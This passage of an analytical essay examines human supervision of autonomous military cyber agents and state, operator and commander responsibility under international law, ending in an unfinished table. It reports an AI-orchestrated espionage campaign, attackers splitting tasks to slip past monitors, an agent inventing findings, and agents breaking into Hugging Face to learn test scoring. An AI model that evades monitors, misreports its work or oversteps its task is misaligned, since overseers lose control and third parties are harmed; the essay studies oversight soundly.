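Suppose State A's agent gives a command that will burn out a city's water pumps in four minutes. An alarm reaches the duty officer after 20 seconds. The officer takes two minutes to find out whose pumps they are and 30 seconds to decide. The stop order takes another ten seconds and arrives a minute before the pumps would burn out. If the agent had instead wiped the server that controls the pumps, which takes two seconds, the officer could only have learned about it afterwards.

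With effects that fast, a person can help only if the agent waits for approval before it acts, as many commercial AI agents do.

### How much one person can review

Suppose A's agent takes 600 consequential actions an hour, such as logging in to a machine or changing a setting, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each. One person can review 120 an hour, or a fifth of them. If the agent waited for approval every time, an hour's work would take five hours, so A lets it take the other actions without review.

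Ten of the 600 actions are unlawful, and the reviewer recognises 70 per cent of those he or she sees. If the reviewed fifth is a random sample, the reviewer catches an average of 10 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 1.4 unlawful actions, and the other 8.6 go ahead.

A could send only high-risk actions for approval. Suppose sorting software flags 100 actions an hour, including eight of the ten unlawful ones. The reviewer now has time to check every flagged action and, with a 70% catch rate, catches 5.6 of the unlawful ones on average. If the software flags only three of the unlawful actions, the reviewer catches an average of 2.1, and even a perfect reviewer would catch only three.

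The improvement therefore depends on the software already being able to identify most of the unlawful actions. Unlawful actions are hard to identify when they look ordinary. In the first attack on the depot, the agent sent a normal pump command to a server on its approved list, so software that looked for unlisted addresses would have let it through.

Sorting also requires a decision about what counts as risky. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had AI models play a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly rule-following reviewer, and label 125 actions by coding agents. The reviewers agreed only moderately. The pragmatic one called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. Human officers might agree more or less, but A would still have to choose whose idea of risk the software should apply.

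### What reviewers catch in experiments

A 70 per cent recognition rate may be an overestimate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid professional testers using the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

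Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most human approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they had little to lose by approving. Still, they were professionals who knew someone was evaluating them.

People supervise better when they can see what an action will lead to. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each from an office agent. Half the requests broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the request looks harmless to anyone who does not know what is in the file.

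Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests. Those with a full log of the agent's earlier steps approved 32.5 per cent, and those with a summary of the combined consequence approved 24.2 per cent. The difference between the log and the summary could be due to chance. The summary gave no advantage over the log when the violation depended on several linked steps: each group approved 7 of 30 such requests. A's officer would face the same difficulty, because "stop pump 7" looks acceptable until somebody connects it to the contractor's customer list.

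Reading more information usually takes longer. The table applies the volunteers' median times and success rates to the example of 600 actions, ten of them unlawful. The last column assumes software has flagged 100 actions, including eight of the unlawful ones.

| What the reviewer sees | Time per request | Unsafe requests refused | Caught without sorting | Caught after sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
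| ordinary prompt | 16 seconds | 45% | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| full log | 39 seconds | 67.5% | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| summary of the consequence | 33 seconds | 76% | 1.4 | 6.1 |

Without sorting, the reviewer with the least information gets through about twice as many requests as the others and so catches slightly more. Careful review helps only once something has reduced the number of requests, and even then it blocks some lawful actions. Volunteers with the summary refused 14 per cent of legitimate requests. At that rate, A's reviewer would block about 13 of the 92 lawful actions the software had flagged.

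### Soldiers and security staff

Military officers may be less prone to automation bias than office workers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young people from the general public who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

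On the easier images, where participants could check the advice for themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. The cadets' training may explain their better performance, but the experiment cannot prove this, and the public had taken the test three years earlier.

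People can also trust a machine too little. Both groups failed to switch to correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, though some participants may have been confident in their first answer. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew disregarded correct information from the ship's combat system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner.

Experiments on cyber defence provide less evidence about supervision. In *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) had 80 software and IT workers defend a simulated cloud network against an AI attacker for 40 rounds. In each round, the player chose one of six parts of the network to protect. Half the players also saw forecasts of how the attack might move, but the forecasts made no statistically reliable difference to how much data the players protected. The players did about as well as two automated defenders, but they had no agent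 to supervise.

Military teams have worked with a defensive agent at least once in public. *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at a 2022 NATO exercise in which three of six teams received a prototype. According to Argonne National Laboratory, the teams had to keep the power grid of an imaginary military base running while they attacked one another. With three teams using the prototype and three working without it, the experiment could show where the prototype needed work, but hardly how reliably people supervise such software. *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* covers 17 teams from NATO's 2025 Locked Shields exercise, but it compares their defence plans with plans made by AI.

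No public experiment appears to measure how often military cyber operators catch an agent's unlawful actions, and results from other settings are an imperfect substitute. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias in experts doing a task from their own work than in paid online workers judging something in which they had no stake. Trained operators might therefore catch far more than Anthropic's testers did.

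But those operators would be working against an adversary who wants to mislead them, on a network they may never have seen. They would also be under time pressure, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes that the effect of time pressure on automation bias seems to depend on the task. An error rate measured in an office therefore can't be assumed to hold in a cyber command. The review-load calculation carries over much better, because no amount of training will let one person study 600 requests an hour.

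### How people supervise agents in practice

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission. This does not by itself show that they are careless, because most of the requests are probably safe. Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, which suggests that they examine a plan more closely than a single command, although a plan also gives them more reasons to object that are unrelated to safety.

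Many users stop reviewing individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to watch the agent and step in when needed instead of approving each action in advance, which works well enough when they can undo a mistake.

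People sometimes can't supervise AI agents at machine speed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they approved actions without thinking about their content, and checked more carefully when the stakes seemed high. An officer who doesn't know that a city's water supply depends on a server may therefore approve an action against it without checking carefully.

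Security staff already have more to review than they can manage. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, only a negligible fraction of which are real break-ins. Automation may also make analysts worse at recognising real break-ins. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice as a machine does more, and so become less able to take over when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents.

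Legally, supervision counts as a precaution only if it is likely to prevent harm. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argues that a state that deploys autonomous software without adequate supervision should have to treat the predictable harm as foreseeable. If a state has tested its reviewers and found that they approve nearly everything, it could hardly claim that it did not foresee the harm.

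### Approving stages instead of actions

People could approve whole stages of an operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that hackers have already worked this way. The company attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful.

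The hackers chose the targets. Claude then mapped the networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data, doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. At its peak it made thousands of requests, often several a second. People approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the choice of data to take. In one sequence, one to four hours of work by Claude required two to ten minutes of human attention. Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

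These estimates come from a company that could see only how the group used Claude, so they may miss human work done elsewhere. The campaign shows that a few approvals can be enough to direct a fast operation, but it isn't evidence that they can keep one lawful, because the hackers were judging only whether a break-in was useful to them.

A could require human approval at the points where the legal questions arise. Its agent would map the depot's network and then stop. A's commander and lawyer would release the agent to attack only if they judged that the depot was a military objective and that the expected civilian harm was not excessive. This leaves the main legal judgements to people and gives them time to decide. However, nobody judges the individual steps between approvals, including any during reconnaissance that might harm a bystander.

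The people who approve a stage also depend on the agent's account of the previous one. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example claiming to have passwords that did not work. This gives A's planners another reason to check the agent's reports against outside intelligence.

An article from AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, proposes a looser arrangement in which the machine would handle fast tactical moves while a commander decided whether the operation was still meeting its strategic goals. That would not have helped the city, because the attack that cut off the water achieved the goal of shutting down the depot.

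### Automatic pauses

An agent could instead work without interruption until something triggers a pause. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A might make its agent pause when it finds an unknown customer on a server, loses contact with its operators, or suddenly takes many more actions than usual.

A person would then decide whether to resume, and the duty to cancel or suspend an attack will often require that decision. But the agent pauses only for the signs of trouble that the designers chose in advance. A pause also does not guarantee a good decision, as OpenAI showed when it missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in.

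Pausing the agent at the wrong time could also be more dangerous than letting it finish, for example if it has disabled a depot's safety system but not yet stopped the pumps. A would have to work out beforehand where the agent can safely stop, and what it should restore if it has to stop elsewhere.

### A second system that watches the first

Software can check every action without getting tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. Hossain and colleagues' monitor, which traces where each file came from, detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. When they let it block actions, the share of tasks in which one agent did something unsafe fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent. At a detection rate of 89 per cent, a monitor that checked all 600 of A's actions would catch about nine of the ten unlawful ones.

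Human reviewers may catch few of the dangerous commands that a monitor lets through. Of the 116 that Anthropic's check missed, the testers refused only six, or about 5 per cent. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, so the commands that the software missed seem to have been harder for people as well. Two automated systems can also share a weakness, which is why Margulies wants systems that work differently to check one another.

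The monitors in these tests also had an easier task than A's would have. They looked for clearly dangerous commands or breaches of a user's stated instructions. A monitor can enforce "do not touch a server with civilian customers" in much the same way, if it can find out who the customers are. Testing whether a monitor can judge when civilian harm is excessive would be far harder, because experts may disagree about the right answer.

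An adversary may also try to deceive the monitor. The hackers in the espionage campaign divided their attack into tasks that each looked legitimate, so a monitor that examined one task at a time might have approved them all. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed attacks against Anthropic's check, which still missed 7 per cent of them after it was improved.

With a monitor in place, people still write the rules, judge the cases it refers to them, and review its mistakes. But even a monitor that only blocks actions can take decisions away from people, because everything it does not block goes ahead. Unless a person has already approved those actions, the software is in effect deciding that they are lawful. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves.

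### Larger teams

Five reviewers could cover all 600 actions and would catch seven of the ten unlawful ones. With ten reviewers, two people could check each action, and they would catch 9.1 if their mistakes were independent. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because both reviewers would see the same misleading screen. Keeping just five reviewers on duty around the clock would take 15 people on eight-hour shifts, without allowing for breaks or days off. That is affordable for one agent, but a thousand agents working at the same rate would need 5,000 reviewers on duty at a time.

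Fatigue reduces what each reviewer can do. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 25 requests and then becomes steadily less reliable. When the system sent every action for review, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 per cent when it sent 64 per cent of actions. This result follows from the assumed rate of fatigue rather than from observing people, but the decline among Anthropic's testers is consistent with it.

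Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, planting deliberate errors to keep them alert, and separating the job of supervising an agent from that of using it. *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration for Augmented Cybersecurity Operations* (Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes a dedicated function for agent oversight in security centres. Planted errors would be especially useful to A, because A could use them to measure how many unlawful actions its reviewers were catching.

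Even when a person makes every legal judgement, a large team may divide an operation so that no reviewer knows enough to judge the attack. For example, one reviewer may see the request to list a server's customers while another sees the command to stop a pump. The team would need somebody to follow each operation as a whole, which would bring back some of the workload that the larger team was supposed to share.

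### When waiting for a person makes things worse

In defence, waiting for approval can cause harm. Suppose an intruder in A's health ministry encrypts 20 computers a minute, and A's agent can disconnect the infected part of the network at once but needs approval first. If ten requests are ahead of the agent's and each review takes 30 seconds, approval arrives after five and a half minutes, and by then the ministry has lost 110 computers.

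An intruder could deliberately lengthen the queue for human review by setting off false alarms. In Turan's simulation, a flood of harmless requests also made the reviewer careless. When the system sent most routine actions for review, 50 harmless requests were enough to give a malicious one a 40 per cent chance of approval.

Little direct evidence shows that requiring human approval lowers performance. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) reports on a hacking contest in which teams that kept a person in the loop solved 2.7 challenges on average, against 5.5 for fully autonomous agents and 7.7 for hybrid systems. But only two teams used autonomous agents and three used hybrid systems, and the better engineers may have chosen to build those. The contest also tested puzzle solving, which is different from defending a ministry's networks.

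An AI assistant could shorten the wait while leaving the decision to people. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes one in a working security centre that gathers evidence from several systems and drafts a report for analysts, who make the final decision. This saves time when an analyst has minutes to decide, but it won't help when the intruder needs only seconds.

For those cases, A's officials could check in advance which patients depend on ministry computers and how quickly staff could reconnect them, and then authorise the agent to disconnect the computers on its own. A person would review each disconnection immediately afterwards and reverse it if it was a mistake. The officials would still make the legal judgement, but they would make it before the intrusion, about a type of response whose effects they had been able to study on their own network.

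## Who answers when nobody understood the system

Even after careful preparation, a state's autonomous cyber agent may do something that none of its people foresaw. Their ignorance rarely affects whether the act is attributed to the state, but it sometimes determines whether the state broke the law. It also often protects the operator from conviction for a war crime. Commanders' liability is harder to determine because part of their job is to inform themselves.

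Suppose State A and State B are at war, and A's cyber command orders its agent to wipe the computers that dispatch fuel lorries for B's air force. The agent does so, then determines that B's technicians could restore the computers from backups in a commercial storage system, and wipes that system too. A hospital in B keeps its patient records and drug orders in the same system. The hospital's network is down for three days, and two patients die after receiving the wrong drugs. Nobody at A's command knew that the hospital used the storage system, and the agent had never targeted backups in a test. Assume that wiping the system counts as an attack.

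### Whether it was A's act

A state can act only through people, so international law needs rules for deciding whose conduct counts as the state's. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility contain these rules, and Haataja's chapter in Liivoja and Väljataga's book applies them to autonomous software.

Under Article 4, a state answers for its organs, which include every part of its government, whatever its function or rank. A's cyber command is an organ, as are the officials who bought or programmed the agent. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) stresses that Article 4 is the right rule for a state's own software, but lawyers often turn to Article 8, which covers private groups and can require proof that the state controlled the particular operation. Under Article 4, B only has to show that A's cyber command launched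 the agent, not that A controlled each of its steps.

Like McFarland, Haataja treats autonomous software as under human control because people set its goal. The developers of Mayhem, which won DARPA's contest, were "often surprised" by its tactical decisions, but it was still pursuing the goal they had given it. Haataja also claims that software cannot act contrary to its instructions, which is harder to accept now that many of OpenAI's agents have recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

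This objection would not help A, however, because Article 7 makes a state responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. In the *Caire* case, Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman, took him to their barracks and later killed him. Mexico was responsible even if the officers had disobeyed orders, because they had appeared to act for the state by using their uniforms and barracks. By the same reasoning, a state can hardly avoid responsibility when a program it uses departs from instructions.

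Purely private conduct is an exception. Haataja imagines an official who secretly alters Stuxnet so that it also damages a competitor of his family's business. Even then, the victim might recognise servers it associates with the state and reasonably believe the operation was official.

State A could also use a private company. If A's law authorises the company to defend government networks and the company hacks back without permission, the hack is still A's act because it is incidental to the company's public task. If the company adds ransomware to make money for itself, A is not responsible.

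Article 8 covers hackers without any public role if they act on A's instructions or under its direction or control. The test for control is strict. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that training, financing and supplying rebels did not by itself give the United States control over their particular operations. By the same reasoning, A would not be responsible merely because it gave hackers malware that they later used.

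If A had instructed the hackers to wipe the dispatch computers and their agent went on to hit the hospital, B would have to show that this was incidental to the mission. Haataja thinks it would be, because the agent was pursuing the goal it had been given. This reasoning fits the backups, since wiping them helped keep the lorries off the road, but it fits less well for an agent that behaves like OpenAI's, which broke into another company mainly to learn how their tests were scored. Article 7 does not extend to private groups, so for them it could matter whether an act was incidental to the mission.

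State A also could not avoid responsibility by giving its agent legal personality, an option that a 2016 European Parliament report suggested considering for the most sophisticated robots. Haataja points out that attribution depends on the agent's actual connection to the state, whatever status A's domestic law gives the agent.

### Whether A broke a rule

Lawyers used to disagree about whether a state could be responsible without being at fault. The Commission answered that "it is only the act of a State that matters, independently of any intention", unless the rule in question requires a particular state of mind. The effect of A's ignorance therefore depends on which rule B accuses it of breaking.

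If the hospital had been in a neutral country, A would have violated that country's sovereignty whatever it knew or intended. Because the hospital was in B, whether A broke the law depends mainly on whether it took feasible precautions. A's planners knew that their agent could choose its own methods and that B's air force used commercial services. If they never asked where the backups were or who else might use the same storage, A probably failed to take those precautions. If they did ask, and good intelligence wrongly indicated that only the air force used the storage, A may not have broken the law.

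Courts can sometimes infer that a state knew more than it admits. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice inferred that Albania knew about mines in its waters that had damaged British warships. The court found Albania responsible for the damage because it had not warned the British.

Because opaque software makes it hard to reconstruct what anyone intended, Marques expects international law to rely increasingly on objective standards: an operation's effects, whether the state caused them, and whether they were reasonably foreseeable. He divides causation into a factual and a legal question. The factual question is easy here, because the hospital would not have lost its network without A's operation. The legal question is whether the connection was direct and foreseeable enough to justify holding A responsible.

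Under this approach, interference by a third party would not necessarily excuse A. Suppose a criminal group had planted false data that led the agent to the storage system. Marques notes that security specialists know such techniques well, so A should have guarded against them. Only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the chain of causation.

A standard based only on effects would hold A responsible for harm that no one could have foreseen, while a foreseeability test would excuse A. Which standard applies depends on the rule in question. Where foreseeability is the test, an objective version has a clear advantage, because A cannot avoid responsibility by failing to seek information that a competent state would have sought.

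### The operator and the claimed responsibility gap

Criminal law generally requires more than a mistake, because a person convicted of a war crime can go to prison, while a state that breaks the law may owe reparation. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), usually requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court has interpreted that phrase to mean virtual certainty.

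The statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians, civilian objects or hospitals, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. A's operator meant to wipe military computers and did not know that the hospital was at risk, so none of these crimes applies.

Abhimanyu George Jain, an international lawyer, examines the resulting "responsibility gap" in Liivoja and Väljataga's book. An operator who has no reason to expect a violation is not culpable, while one who launches the agent knowing and intending that it will attack civilians can be guilty. The difficult case is an operator who suspects that the agent might attack civilians and launches it anyway.

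Many legal systems would call this recklessness. A related continental idea, *dolus eventualis*, covers people who foresee a risk and accept it. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians, but the ICC held in *Lubanga* that the Rome Statute's usual standard does not include *dolus eventualis*. Some commentators doubt that the drafters meant to excuse wilful blindness. English law, for instance, can treat people as knowing something if they chose not to check because they did not want the answer. That could include an officer who cancels a test for fear of what it will reveal.

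Jain thinks the gap is narrower in practice than in theory, because courts routinely infer intent from conduct. Someone who stabs another person in the stomach will struggle to persuade a court that he did not mean to kill. In the *Galić* case, there were no military targets near a Sarajevo market that was shelled, so judges inferred that the shelling was deliberate or reckless. An ICC prosecutor could similarly infer what an operator must have known from the agent's test record and the precautions taken, and the defendant could try to rebut the inference.

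Suppose the agent had wiped civilian storage in 95 of its 100 tests. The operator would be nearly certain that it would do so again. Jain doubts that the law can sensibly distinguish this operator from one who is completely certain. But he accepts that "must have known" is a far stricter standard than "should have known". The inference would therefore apply only to the worst cases, and not to an operator whose agent had never targeted backups before.

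He also concedes that this practice turns the most extreme recklessness into intent. A defendant could fairly object that the statute's drafters chose a narrower crime. The question may seldom reach the ICC, which concentrates on the gravest crimes, usually large-scale or systematic ones. A case involving one hospital and two deaths would probably not qualify, though a national court might hear it.

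Prosecutors would also have to prove beyond reasonable doubt who launched the agent. Jain finds this standard less uniform than it sounds, citing research suggesting that American juries often convict when they think the probability of guilt is only 50 to 75 per cent. This might make some convictions for cyber operations easier to obtain, but it also increases the risk of wrongful convictions.

In the remaining cases, Jain thinks criminal punishment is inappropriate as well as difficult. Violations of the law of armed conflict often arise from how an institution works, so Jain thinks the party to the conflict should answer for them. This argument is persuasive when applied to an operator who followed an approved procedure with an approved agent, but less so when applied to the people who approved the procedure and the agent.

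### Whether software can be a commander's subordinate

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by the forces under their control. If A's operator had deliberately attacked the hospital and the commander had let it happen, the doctrine would apply. But if the operator committed no crime, there may be none for the commander to prevent or punish.

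In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) propose treating the weapon itself as the subordinate. They argue that it resembles a soldier because both can make their own decisions, but only within an organised system through which the commander gives orders, monitors what happens and corrects mistakes.

The commander must have had effective control, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish crimes. With software, this could include changing its instructions, stopping it or withdrawing it. A's commander probably had such control if the agent reported back and would stop on command. Control is more doubtful once software enters an isolated network, as Stuxnet did. If the software pursues a goal outside the commander's orders, Buchan and Tsagourias think command responsibility cannot arise.

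Commanders therefore have an incentive to give up control, because doing so makes them harder to convict. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that the duty to control continues after launch, and that reasonable commanders would not deploy a weapon they had not tested or could not control or reliably predict. That argument helps a prosecutor show that the commander was careless, but the prosecutor must still prove separately that the commander had effective control when the crime was about to happen.

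The commander must also have known, or under the Rome Statute "should have known", about the crimes. Buchan and Tsagourias read the Statute's wording as a negligence standard that requires commanders to seek information. Malik and colleagues point out that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set prosecutors a higher bar. Its appeal judges in the *Blaškić* case required information that had actually put the commander on notice, and held that knowing of just any risk was not enough. A commander may receive no such information before an agent working at machine speed has done the harm.

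Under the broader standard, A's commander could not use a lack of technical expertise as a defence. Buchan and Tsagourias expect commanders to learn a weapon's capabilities and limits, question its output, and heed published evidence of defects. Commanders must also install available updates that would help the weapon tell military networks from civilian ones, and prevent automatic updates that might make it worse at this. They do not have to predict everything the weapon will do. If A's commander studied the test results and reasonably concluded that the agent would leave commercial storage alone, the mistake would not be criminal.

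Buchan and Tsagourias think that if the commander then learned the agent was heading for a hospital on a network nobody at A could reach, the duty to prevent the crime might require warning B. A warning would expose the operation, so few commanders would welcome that. Punishing software would serve no purpose, so after the event the duty to repress crimes would mean repairing the agent or withdrawing it until it was safe. They would extend this duty to a new commander who takes over the agent, although international courts have so far rejected liability for crimes committed under a predecessor.

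The weakest part of the proposal is the claim that software can commit the underlying crime. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a software agent may have the necessary knowledge, but they prefer to argue that a wrongful act is enough. They compare the agent to a mentally impaired soldier who kills civilians. The soldier may not be guilty, but a commander who failed to stop the killing can still be liable.

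The comparison does not quite fit the hospital. Directing an attack against civilians is a crime only if it is intentional, and some accidental civilian deaths are lawful. If nobody intended to attack civilians, the court might have no wrongful act on which to base the commander's liability. To hold the commander liable, it would also have to accept that software is part of the commander's "forces". The Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and a defence lawyer would urge the same caution here.

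Finally, the crime must result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. In the *Bemba* case, some ICC judges required a high probability that proper action would have prevented the crimes, while others thought no causal link was necessary. Buchan and Tsagourias would find a sufficient link if A's commander had detected a fault in the code and could have corrected it, but did not.

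### How the result changes with what people knew

The table varies the facts of the hospital case. It assumes that A's commander could have stopped the agent.

| What A's people knew | State A | Operator | Commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| They checked thoroughly and had good reason to think the storage was purely military | responsible for the act, but perhaps no breach | no war crime | no war crime |
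| Nobody asked who else used the storage | probably breached its duty to take precautions | careless, but probably no war crime | liable only if a court accepts that software can be a subordinate |
| The commander ignored a report that the agent often wiped shared storage, and the operator never saw it | almost certainly in breach | probably no war crime | a much stronger case on knowledge, but the same doubt about software |
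| Both knew that patients would almost certainly die, and that the harm was clearly excessive | in breach | guilty of a war crime | guilty as a perpetrator, for ordering the attack |

In the second and third rows, A may have to make reparation although no one goes to prison. Some lawyers regard that as a failure of accountability. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed a doctrine of "war torts" that would address the problem through state responsibility. This seems fair in the second row, because the carelessness may have been spread across an organisation. In the third, a particular person ignored a clear warning, and it is uncomfortable that the case against that person depends on whether a program counts as a soldier.

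### When launching the agent is itself the wrong

A can break the law before the agent harms anyone, because planners who launch it without taking feasible precautions have already breached Article 57.

No equivalent international crime covers a person who launches a poorly understood agent that happens to cause no harm. The commander might still face punishment for neglect of duty under A's own military law. Buchan and Tsagourias regard command responsibility as punishment for neglecting a duty, but even they apply it only once a harmful act has been committed or begun.

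But if civilians do suffer, a careless launch can become evidence of intent. Jain cites the ICC's judgment against Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia commander, which held that an attack made without discrimination or precaution may amount to an attack on civilians. A prosecutor might use this against someone who released an untested, destructive agent into a network they knew was full of hospitals. It would be much harder to use against A's commander, who had tests and a military target.

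The position changes if A uses the same agent again. After the hospital deaths, A's people know that the agent targets backups and that backups may share storage with civilian data. If the commander launches it unchanged and it disables a second hospital's systems, the commander can no longer plausibly claim ignorance. Buchan and Tsagourias think the commander could then face charges as a perpetrator or accomplice, as well as for failing to prevent the crime, though a prosecutor would still have to prove the required intent or knowledge.

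### What legislatures can check

International courts hear few such cases, so domestic institutions would have to do much of the checking. Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, argues in Liivoja and Väljataga's book that autonomous software could weaken democratic control over decisions that lead to war.

Some parliaments, including those of Germany and Sweden, must normally approve troop deployments abroad, but software can enter a foreign network without any troops leaving home. Governments that need approval to start a war can also often respond to a sudden attack without it, and that is when they are most likely to rely on automatic systems. Deeks shares Haataja's fear of escalation at machine speed, and adds that a third country could set two such systems against each other. She acknowledges that some scholars think fears of cyber escalation are exaggerated. But autonomy may weaken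 the restraints those scholars point to, since a state can't easily signal its intentions if its software acts before officials know who the opponent is.

She also expects power to shift within governments. Diplomats and justice officials who would normally have a say before a conflict may lose it to the defence ministry, which runs the software. The decision would then exclude people who might have raised concerns about, for example, harm to a hospital.

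She proposes acting before deployment. Legislatures should acquire their own technical expertise and consider legally limiting what the executive may develop and use. Civilian officials and lawyers from several departments should help write the rules for the software. Acting early is sensible because a parliament can't debate a four-second exchange while it is happening.

Secrecy makes even later review difficult. Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in six democracies and concluded that at most one, the American intelligence committees, could now lawfully receive a report on a particular autonomous operation when it was authorised, and only for covert action under intelligence law. Britain's committee can look into an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over. Australia's may not review particular operations at all, and Germany's does not oversee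 the military's cyber forces. These findings rest on the researchers' own reading of the statutes.

Under American law, the Pentagon must notify Congress in writing within 48 hours of certain sensitive operations, mainly those to kill or capture particular people, but it reports offensive military cyber operations in quarterly briefings.

Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify an oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an offensive autonomous operation that could affect civilian infrastructure. The minister could postpone a full review while the operation was running, but would have to give reasons. The proposal exempts purely defensive tools, and a government might try to label software that strikes back abroad as defensive.

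The notice would list the target and the foreseeable effects on civilians. In the hospital case, it would have listed the dispatch computers but not the hospital, because A's officials did not know about it. A committee that relied on the notice would have shared their mistake. The proposal's more promising provision would let members question the technical reviewers in private. A member might ask what the agent does when its target has backups elsewhere, and whether anyone has tested this. But members are unlikely to think of that question unless they or their advisers know something about how such agents behave.

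## What states have accepted about human control

No treaty creates a duty of human control over cyber operations. A parliament or court can therefore hold its government to such a duty only if that duty follows from the existing rules on attacks or has become customary law.

### When a practice becomes law

The statute of the International Court of Justice describes custom as "a general practice accepted as law". The International Law Commission, in its 2018 conclusions on custom, separates this into two elements. The first is a practice among states that is widespread, representative and consistent, though it need not be universal. The second is that states follow the practice because they think the law requires or permits it.

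The second element excludes practices that states follow only because they are sensible. If every cyber command had an officer watch its agents, but only because agents are unreliable and ministers want to avoid surprises, the practice would be common but would not amount to a rule. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, France pointed out that states had seldom prosecuted foreign sailors for collisions on the high seas. The judges replied that this restraint could show a custom only if those states had felt obliged to hold back.

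Governments' statements can be evidence of both elements, so a text adopted by consensus at the UN may help establish a custom. It can't create one by itself, and its value as evidence depends on its wording and on what governments said when they accepted it.

### The 2026 text on autonomous weapons

Governments have come closest to agreeing on a rule on human control in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the convention's Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) containing elements for a future instrument. The group adopted it by consensus, meaning that the United States, Russia and China did not object.

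The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the elements for delegates a week later. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. He said it also requires that people can understand a system's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

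This last requirement is the closest any UN text comes to a rule on human understanding, but the chair softened it the day before the report's adoption. He explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the new draft required only that the system "can be understood" (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, transcript for 3 September). The older wording would have required State A to ensure that its people understood their agent, while the new wording might be satisfied if they could have understood it but never tried.

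The text lost a good deal more in its final months. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21, compares the final report with the June draft. The table applies some of the changes to A's fuel-depot agent, assuming for now that the text covers it.

| In the June draft | In the final report | What it would have meant for A |
|---|---|---|
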